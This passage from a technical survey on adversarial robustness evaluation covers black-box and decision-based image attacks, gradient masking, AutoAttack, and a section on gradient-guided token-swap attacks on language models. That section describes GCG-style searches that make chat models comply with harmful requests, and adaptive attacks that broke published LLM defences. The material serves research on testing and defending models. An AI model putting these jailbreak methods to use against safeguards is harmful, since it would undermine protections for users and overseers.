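where eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere. This *finite difference* takes two queries for each number in the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that comes to 6,144 queries for one gradient, and a 100-step attack would need 614,400. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, work out the cost for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels as 536,406 queries per gradient. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single gradient would take about three hours.

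Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimisation"), estimates the derivatives for a small batch of pixels and changes those pixels before moving on to another batch, rather than estimating the whole gradient first. It also searches among fewer variables than there are pixels and tries the most important pixels first. They report that it did about as well as the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack.

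Other methods change every pixel at once. *Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation*, or SPSA, draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the picture, and computes

g = [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ · v

This takes two queries regardless of the picture's size. For example, a picture might have two pixels and a true gradient of (3, 1). If v is (+1, +1), the loss rises along v at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is (4, 4). If v is (+1, −1), the rate is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). Each estimate is wrong, but their average is (3, 1) because the other pixel's contribution to each entry cancels.

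In a larger picture, more influences have to cancel out. Suppose all 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 picture have the same size. After 256 random draws, which take 512 queries, the estimate has the right sign for only about 61% of the derivatives. But a step along those signs raises the loss by nearly a quarter as much as a step along the exact ones, and by about 12 times as much as random signs typically would. Estimating the full gradient would take 12 times as many queries.

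*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) work similarly but draw the random changes from a bell curve. Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 2 brightness steps and up to 300 attack steps. Their version of ZOO left out some of its shortcuts for large pictures. The table shows the network's accuracy after each attack.

| Estimates per attack step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
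|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, SPSA reduced an undefended network's accuracy to below 5% after 2,048 runs of the network, a third of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences.

### Defences that fell to SPSA

SPSA can work across flat stretches, where backpropagation fails, because it measures the effect of a finite change to the input. In the earlier example of rounding each pixel to the nearest quarter, this change pushes some pixels across a threshold, and their jumps make up for the pixels that stay the same. SPSA therefore measures roughly the average slope of the staircase, and the attacker doesn't have to design a substitute for the rounding, which BPDA requires.

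Uesato and colleagues attacked two of the defences from earlier sections with SPSA. JPEG compression had kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against transferred examples with a budget of 2 brightness steps, and SPSA reduced this to 0%. PixelDefend had kept 75% on CIFAR-10 against transferred FGSM examples with a budget of 8 steps. SPSA reduced this to about 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA, an unrelated way around the missing gradient.

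Each query to PixelDefend runs its whole purification loop, which made the attack so slow that Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images. They point out that a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples, so the defence may have seemed stronger than it was because it was slow to run.

Estimating the gradient has little advantage when the real gradient is useful. Uesato and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap for another such network, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

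Gradient estimates can fail in the same way as gradients. In the first section's one-dimensional example, the loss is flat until t = 2, so a finite difference over one brightness step gives zero, as backpropagation does. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note that masking can defeat finite-difference attacks, and propose a method that doesn't estimate gradients.

### Random search

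Square Attack makes a random change to the picture, keeps it if the result is better, and discards it otherwise. "Better" means a smaller margin between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. The version for a per-pixel budget has these steps:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change for the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
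3. Query the network, and keep the new square only if the margin has shrunk.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The squares get smaller as the attack goes on, much as Auto-PGD reduces its step size. In the ImageNet tests, the first square covers 5% of the picture, and the attack halves this share at fixed points between the 10th and the 8,000th query. For a picture 299 pixels wide, the side of the square falls from 67 pixels to 4.

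Square Attack has little reason to try intermediate values, because successful perturbations under a per-pixel budget usually change nearly every pixel by the full ε. It changes square patches because convolutional networks examine a picture through small square filters, and a square patch fully covers the filter at more positions than any other shape of the same area. A 6 by 6 patch fully covers a 3 by 3 filter at 16 positions, while a 3 by 12 patch does so at 10. In a test on ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for an attack that scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, with independent signs.

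The next table shows results for three undefended ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the initial stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures. The perturbation budget was generous, at about 13 brightness steps, but the attack still saved many queries. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so 197 queries is less than a two-thousandth of the number needed to estimate one gradient by finite differences.

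Random search also did well against masked gradients. One MNIST defence, like the logit squeezing described earlier, penalised large logits. A single run of PGD left it with 70.6% accuracy, and PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce this to 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack, with 20,000 queries, reduced accuracy to 2.6%. Each pixel in a new square can jump from one end of its permitted range to the other, which often moves the image past a flat region or a small bump in the loss.

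### When the network returns only a label

Score-based attacks need scores that change when the input changes slightly. Many services return only a label, and saturated probabilities can be just as uninformative. If a network's logits are so large that it reports probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, a slightly altered picture gets the same scores, so SPSA and Square Attack get no information about whether the change helped.

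For an attacker who sees only labels, almost every small change to a correctly classified picture produces the same answer. Labels become informative at the boundary between classes, so decision-based attacks start on the misclassified side and move toward the original picture. Brendel and colleagues' *Boundary Attack*, which fooled the differentially private network in the previous section, can start from any misclassified picture, however different from the original. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes it as a form of rejection sampling. The attack proposes a random change that brings the picture closer to the original and queries the network. It keeps the change if the network's answer is still wrong and otherwise tries another.

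*HopSkipJump*, a 2019 attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses the model's labels to estimate which way to change a picture. It first finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original picture and a misclassified one. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. At the boundary, it tries many small random changes, adds up those that lead to a wrong answer, and subtracts those that lead to the correct one. The sum points roughly straight across the boundary into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction, then moves back towards the original until it meets the boundary again, usually closer to the original than before.

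Each query gives only one of two answers, so the estimated direction is rough. For a CIFAR-10 image and a nearly flat decision boundary, 100 random changes give a direction whose cosine with the ideal one is about 0.14, compared with typically 0.02 for a random direction.

### Where these attacks fail

Image size matters most for methods that estimate a gradient. A 299 by 299 colour image has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so SPSA needs about 87 times as many random draws for an equally good estimate if the derivatives are similar in size. A service can also limit the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues point out that several users working together could share the queries, but an evaluator testing a slow defence on one computer cannot divide the work this way.

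Randomised outputs especially hinder methods that compare two answers. Suppose a new square lowers the margin by 0.01, but the defence's random choices make each measured margin vary by about 0.1. Comparing one query of each picture identifies the better one only 53% of the time. To be right 98% of the time, the attacker would have to average about 800 queries of each. This is probably how the random ensembles of the previous section blocked Square Attack. A halving search for the boundary can also fail, since one misleading label sends it into the wrong half of the line.

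Purification reduces the information an attacker gets from each query. When Hashemi and colleagues queried Defense-GAN with noisy digits, it removed much of the noise before classifying them, so the logits varied too little to train a good substitute. The attack succeeded on 12 of 15 digits. A substitute trained on noisy digits with their ordinary labels, without querying the defence during training, worked better. It led to adversarial examples for all 100 digits in a second test. Neither test set a fixed limit on the size of the change.

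A failed black-box attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several attacks on an MNIST network that had been trained against changes limited per pixel, but they instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2.5. Accuracy was 2.4% under Square Attack, 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts, and 94.9% under SignHunter, a black-box attack that had done well on ImageNet. SignHunter searched only changes of equal size in every pixel, while the most damaging changes under a Euclidean limit tend to be concentrated in a few pixels.

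## Do discrete tokens protect language models from gradient attacks?

The attacks described so far alter pictures, where an attacker can change each pixel value by a small amount. Text has no equivalent of a small change. A language model's software splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed *vocabulary* that often has 50,000 or more entries. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers, in a table. The rest of the network works only with embeddings.

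Everything after the embedding lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding. Networks with rounding or threshold units need a straight-through estimator, but here only the attacker's choices are discrete. If the attacker moves an embedding slightly along the gradient, the resulting vector matches no token. The nearest token is usually still the original one, so rounding to it undoes the move. The attacker therefore has to swap whole tokens, while the gradient describes only the effect of infinitely small changes to an embedding.

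### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, even though tokens are discrete. It represents each token as a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the token's row, just as a lookup does, but the multiplication has a derivative.

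Write E_a for the embedding of the current token a, E_b for that of a possible replacement b, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to entry b of the one-hot vector is E_b·g. The swap lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. If the loss were linear, it would therefore change by

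ΔL ≈ E_b·g − E_a·g = (E_b − E_a)·g

A single backward pass gives g at every position, so the estimate for each swap takes only a little extra arithmetic. A text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single swaps, and measuring them all would take about a million runs of the model. (The estimate has defensive uses too. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose token swaps that make a model's output less useful for training a copy.)

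Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about the Soweto township made the classifier switch its label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, the classifier mislabeled more than 90% of items with at least 90% confidence.

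Adversarial training with HotFlip reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on small changes to the embeddings reduced it only to 87.43%, perhaps because those changes don't correspond to any real text.

### When the estimate ranks swaps wrongly

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the text contains A. The loss depends on the embedding (u, v) at that position:

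L = 4 + 2u + v − u²

At A, the loss is 4 and the gradient is (2, 1). The attacker wants to raise the loss.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | +3 | +2 |
| C | (3, 0) | +6 | −3 |

The estimate ranks C first, but replacing A with C lowers the loss from 4 to 1. The gradient is correct, since a small move from A towards C raises the loss. The loss reaches 5 a third of the way to C and then falls, but no token lies at the peak.

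C is also further from A than B is, and a linear estimate tends to get worse with distance. *Faster-GCG* (2024) therefore penalises distant tokens. In the example, subtracting 2 for each unit of distance leaves scores of about 0.17 for B and 0 for C, which puts them in the right order. On a real model, the paper compared the gradient's ranking of 64 swaps with their ranking by measured loss. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.044 without the penalty and 0.285 with it. The 64 swaps were already the gradient's top-ranked ones, so the result doesn't show whether they were better than the rest of the vocabulary.

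Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, provide some evidence that the gradient is a poor guide to which token swaps will help, though better than chance. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model, to work out what the feature represents. Among the 1,024 swaps that the gradient ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the top-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, swaps with favourable gradients helped more often than others.

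### Attacks that missed known solutions

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two leading text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models. The attacks could choose up to 30 tokens and had to make a model produce a given toxic phrase. With the tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further to avoid harmful output. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time on the same models.

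Vicuna's low figures could reflect real robustness or weak attacks. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built cases in which they knew that a successful text existed:

1. Take passages from Wikipedia.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of each passage, trying all the possible ones or a random million, and record which token GPT-2 produces next.
3. Keep the passages where the next token is almost always the same but occasionally differs.
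4. Make the rarest of these next tokens the target, and ask the attack to find a sequence that produces it.

For example, the model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the likely continuation is a closing bracket. The targets in the test had a probability of one in a million. Brute force had already found a solution to every case, so any score below 100% meant the attack had missed solutions that existed.

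The ARCA attack solved 11.1% of the cases and the GBDA attack solved 3.1%. When they could choose ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses would succeed about 63% of the time. Both attacks did worse than that, though they probably ran the model far fewer times.

Carlini and colleagues used harmless words as targets and ran this test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of computation. But GPT-2 had been the easiest of the three models to attack. If the attacks usually miss solutions on GPT-2, their failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that Vicuna is robust.

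### Why pictures were easier

Some language models also accept pictures, which a vision network turns into lists of numbers in the same form as token embeddings. These lists don't have to match any token, so an attacker can use points between tokens, such as the peak between A and C in the example. The whole path from the pixels to the output is differentiable, so ordinary PGD works.

Carlini and colleagues attacked four such models with up to 500 steps of PGD. Every attack succeeded, including those on models built on Vicuna, the language model that had resisted nearly all the text attacks. Vicuna's training had therefore not removed the harmful behaviour or made it unreachable.

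The experiment didn't prove that text could produce the same behaviour, because a picture can give the model inputs that no sequence of tokens can. The attacks also had no tight limit on how much they could change the picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack might succeed.

### Shortlisting and measuring

The next month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better text attack, which searches for text that makes a chat model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The attack uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on a sample from the shortlist and keeps the swap with the best measured loss. In the three-token example, both B and C would make the shortlist, and measuring their losses would show that B is better.

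The attack can still work when the gradient is quite inaccurate, because it chooses each swap using the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one.

Zou and colleagues got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. In a stricter test that required the model to produce an exact string, their method succeeded 88% of the time. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, succeeded 25% of the time, and GBDA never did. AutoPrompt also shortlists and measures swaps. The main difference is that it considers only one position in the text at each step, while the newer method compares swaps across all positions.

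These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Carlini and colleagues, who used different targets. But the two studies came out a month apart and attacked the same family of models, so the improvement must have come mostly from the search.

### What has improved since

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods on four newer language models. They gave each method the same compute limit and ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached. HotFlip came last by a clear margin. The best was a variant of Zou and colleagues' method that samples candidates slightly differently. Its average rank was about 3, compared with about 4.5 for the original.

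One of the other methods was a kind of random search, made by replacing the gradient in the winning method with random numbers. Its average rank was about 5, close to that of Zou and colleagues' method. The winner ranked about two places higher than its random version, and this gap is a better measure of what the gradient contributes because the two methods are otherwise very similar. The gap is statistically significant, but a defence that removed the gradient completely would still leave the attacker with a competitive method.

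*Claudini* (2026) includes a more recent test, in which the attacker chooses 15 tokens to make the model produce 10 random target tokens. A solution should exist because 15 tokens leave room for an instruction to repeat the target, and a method can't succeed by exploiting the target's meaning because the tokens are random. On one model, with targets not used in development, the strongest existing method reached an average loss of 4.02 with its default settings and 2.45 after automated tuning. A method designed by an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. If these losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, the model typically gave each target token a probability of about 2%, 9% and 77%, respectively.

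Another agent, running GPT-5.5, noticed that the target would fit inside the input and started the search with it there, which reduced the loss to 0.04. The researchers excluded this result from their main comparison because it came from a shortcut rather than a better search method. Still, it confirms that very good solutions existed and that established methods had fallen far short of them.

Researchers have also used gradients to recover a text from a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different texts give different hidden states, so only one text matches a given set of them. On GPT-2, the paper's own method, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to try, recovered every text. Brute force eventually succeeded too but took several orders of magnitude longer, and an older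 gradient method recovered none of the texts.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched in continuous embedding space and then tested the tokens nearest to the point the search reached. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. When the first choice was wrong, the right token usually ranked close behind it. Most errors involved common words such as articles and prepositions, whose embeddings have many near neighbours. In a direct comparison, the 2025 method, which checks real tokens throughout the search, recovered all the texts and was at least 27 times faster.

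This is an easier problem than most attacks face. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the search can find one token before starting on the next. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has to test at most 500,000 candidates, compared with about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. An attacker who wants a particular output usually cannot check each token separately.

Gradient search is only one way to attack a language model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with several kinds of tuned, adaptive attack. The attacks defeated most of the defences in over 90% of attempts, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

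### Protection or search cost?

Limiting an attacker to real tokens removes some options, and a tight enough limit can leave few adversarial examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level classifier using only word swaps that were likely to preserve the sentence's meaning. With one or two swaps, they could fool it on just 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. That protection came mainly from the rules about meaning, which don't apply to an attacker who can send a chat model nonsense.

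Without such rules, discreteness seems mainly to make attacks harder to find. Vicuna resisted the text attacks of June 2023, but a better search succeeded against it in July. The search also takes only a modest amount of computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each run 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly what one run of Zou and colleagues' original attack needs on these models. A processor that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish a run in about 17 minutes. Larger models and longer targets require more computation, and the search can still get stuck, so some models may resist for longer. If a model also accepts pictures, an attacker may be able to avoid the token search.

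## How can an evaluator tell real robustness from hidden gradients?

Evaluators usually report the result of testing a defence as one number, the network's accuracy under attack. High accuracy can mean that the network is robust or that the attack worked badly. Athalye and colleagues checked how often researchers had confused the two in published evaluations, and listed signs that an attack is failing.

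### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues started with the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and kept those claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They left out two whose claims were proved mathematically and one claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks. The remaining nine were all claimed to hold up against attackers who knew about the defence. The team attacked each one under the threat model its designers had chosen, so a successful attack directly contradicted the original claim.

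| Defence | How it obfuscates gradients | Test data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
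| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | No sign of it | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na and colleagues) | No sign of it | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The study counts six of these as completely broken, though two of the six kept 5% and 9% accuracy under attack, and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The table shows each defence without the adversarial training that some designers added.

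Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how far an input lies from its neighbours, differs from the rest of the group because Ma and colleagues used it to detect adversarial examples, not to classify them correctly. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence, but their paper argued that attackers would find it hard to evade because their own adaptive attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without using any of their new techniques. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on the original classifier, ignoring the detector, and the detector missed them.

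Nine papers from one year are a small sample, but Athalye and colleagues did not pick them for being easy to break. The designers had tested these defences and reviewers had accepted the results, but both missed the problem in seven of the nine cases. The problem is hard to rule out because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and a single successful attack disproves the claim of robustness.

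### Five warning signs

The study lists five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
5. A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

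An iterative attack can adjust its direction after each step, so it should beat a single-step attack. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including ignoring the gradient. When Square beats PGD, as it did on the denoisers described earlier, PGD must have been following a gradient that pointed in a poor direction.

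The study suggests sampling at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. Random sampling is a very inefficient way to fool a network, so if it works where a gradient attack fails, the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples that are fairly easy to find.

Gomes points out that an attacker who can change an image without limit can make every pixel mid-grey, leaving the network nothing to classify. If a network keeps any accuracy under an unlimited attack, the attack is therefore faulty.

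The fifth sign follows from the definition of a budget, since every change within 8/255 is also within 16/255. When Gomes doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for a range of CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under PGD fell from 65% to 37% on a robust network by Gowal and colleagues, but only from 73.5% to 70% on one trained by adversarial interpolation. AutoAttack cut the second network's accuracy to 39% at the smaller budget, so PGD had missed about two thirds of the adversarial examples.

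### Passing the tests

A warning sign shows that an attack is failing, but an evaluator who sees none can't conclude that the attack is working well. Athalye and colleagues said that their list of signs might not cover every case of masking, but many designers have used it to argue that a defence does not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight such papers from 2019 to 2022 and offers a counterexample to that argument.

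Their example is *parametric noise injection*, by Rakin and colleagues, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations. Each value v becomes

v + α · η

where η is a random draw from a bell curve and α is a strength that the network learns during adversarial training. According to its designers, the defence shows none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with and without the noise, then attacked them using ten steps of PGD with five restarts. They also attacked the noisy networks using PGD with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. The table shows robust accuracy for the form of the defence that adds noise to the weights.

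| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise seems to help by up to ten points under ordinary PGD, but with EOT the noisy network does worse than the plain one in every row. The same was true of every other version tested. The noise may also have weakened the attack used in training, a problem that had already hurt thermometer encoding.

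The five tests probably miss the noise because it weakens PGD without stopping it. PGD averages out some of the noise over its ten steps, so it still beats FGSM, which left the first noisy network at 77.60% accuracy. A larger budget would also still help PGD. The tests detect attacks that have gone badly wrong, and an attack that overstates accuracy by 8 or 16 points may pass all five.

Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the five tests on their own ImageNet networks, so their counterexample relies on the claim in the defence's original paper that it passes them. They recommend adding EOT to the list but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases.

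### A recent use of the checklist

Designers still cite the 2018 guidelines as evidence that a defence is sound. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a module called A3 that rescales the activations in a late layer. They made it differentiable to reduce the risk of obfuscated gradients, then checked three properties from the guidelines to confirm that it had none. (Differentiability is no guarantee, since the denoisers that defeated PGD were differentiable too.)

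The paper's own results give reason for doubt. In one experiment, a network trained with A3 was tested with A3 switched off. The table compares this with the full defence and with ordinary adversarial training, all using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 48.87% | 46.72% |
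| Trained with A3, module on | 57.01% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds about 8 points of accuracy under PGD but less than 1 under AutoAttack. At test time, the module seems to do little besides weaken PGD. Training with A3 may have made the network slightly more robust, since accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 2.4 points even with the module off.

Small logits are one possible cause. The module shrinks activations, and the network's average confidence in its correct answers on unaltered images fell from 84% to 71%. Logits that are close together can weaken cross-entropy attacks, as seemed to happen with GAIRAT. Gonçalves and colleagues could test this by multiplying the logits by a constant during the PGD attack.

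### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would no longer have to tune attacks by hand. Its standard version runs four attacks on each picture:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong classes. It looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, treating the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point.
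- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein chose attacks that work differently, so they would be unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two follow the gradient of a loss while keeping the change to the image within a fixed budget, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients.

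Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure that the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

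The next table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack in AutoAttack. Zhang and Xu's network uses adversarial interpolation, and Xiao and colleagues' network uses the k-winners-take-all activation.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
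| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

FAB found no adversarial examples on the k-winners-take-all network, while Square reduced its accuracy to about 20%. On Chan and colleagues' network, Square was by far the weakest attack. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks on any model, but each of the other three was 59 points or more behind on at least one. On Madry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks agreed to within half a point and Square did worse than all of them, as expected if the gradients are useful.

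Randomised defences need a different version. Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each Auto-PGD step, and had Square keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary between classes, where a little randomness can return the input to its original class. This version lowered accuracy below the reported figure in all nine of their tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

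Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. It runs the same attacks on every network, so it cannot work around a component that its designers did not anticipate. For example, it overestimated the robustness of DiffPure and the random ensembles with denoisers.

### Attacks designed for the defence

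An adaptive attack avoids this limitation because its designer studies the defence first. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can start again. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which give a fair result only if developers have not adjusted the system in response to them.

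They also ask designers to state exactly what they claim, for example 90% accuracy within a budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. Others can then try to disprove the claim. Releasing the code and the trained network makes this much easier, but only four of the nine papers had released complete source code at the time.

An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results picture by picture, counting a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool a network on a different five of ten pictures, either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true robust accuracy is 0% because every picture has an adversarial example. AutoAttack combines its results in this way, which is why the figure in the last column for the k-winners-take-all network is lower than the others.

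A designer can test a defence with an adaptive attack and still wrongly conclude that it is robust. All nine papers examined in the 2018 study had argued that their defences resisted adaptive attacks. An outside researcher has much more reason than the designer to keep improving an attack that has failed.

Breaking a defence now seldom requires a new idea. Tramèr and colleagues argued this in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* repeats the point four years later. The later paper describes the task as rigorously applying known techniques until the defence breaks or the evaluator has tried them all.

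### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, the evaluator usually doesn't know whether an adversarial example existed. Zimmermann and colleagues removed this uncertainty by altering the network so that one must exist. The idea resembles Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test of text attacks.

The test keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer:

1. Reset the final layer, so that the network's answers have no meaning.
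2. Retrain that layer to sort inputs into two new classes, so that each test picture falls in one class and some other picture within the budget falls in the other.
3. Adjust the layer's bias so that random search can't easily find the second picture.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the altered network.

A good attack should find every planted adversarial example. If it misses some, it is too weak for the evaluator to trust its results on the real network, where nobody knows whether adversarial examples exist. The evaluator can discover this weakness without designing a better attack.

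Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because a planted example may be easier to find than a natural one, and replacing the last layer could remove the cause of the masking. For instance, if the original layer produced huge logits that saturated the softmax, a new layer with ordinary logits would let the attack succeed.

### Measuring masking directly

Gomes tried to replace these yes-or-no tests with a measure of how badly a network's gradients mislead an attacker. Two of the study's five measures worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the change FGSM makes and the change ten steps of PGD make, where 1 means the same direction. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average similarity between PGD's total change after each iteration and its total change after the next. If the gradient is reliable, PGD should keep moving in roughly the direction it started.

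The weakest measure compared the gradient at the picture with the gradient at the nearest point on the class boundary, which it used another attack, DeepFool, to find. Gomes suggests that DeepFool may have worked better on some networks than others, and that the comparison may be unfair to robust networks because their boundaries are further away.

The table gives the two best measures for several CIFAR-10 networks, with their accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255.

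| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Under FGSM | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 100 epochs | 0.06 | 0.04 | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| Undefended, 20 epochs | 0.29 | 0.17 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training, after collapse | 0.07 | 0.06 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 76.0% | 39.0% |
| PGD training | 0.72 | 0.59 | 35.0% | 27.5% |

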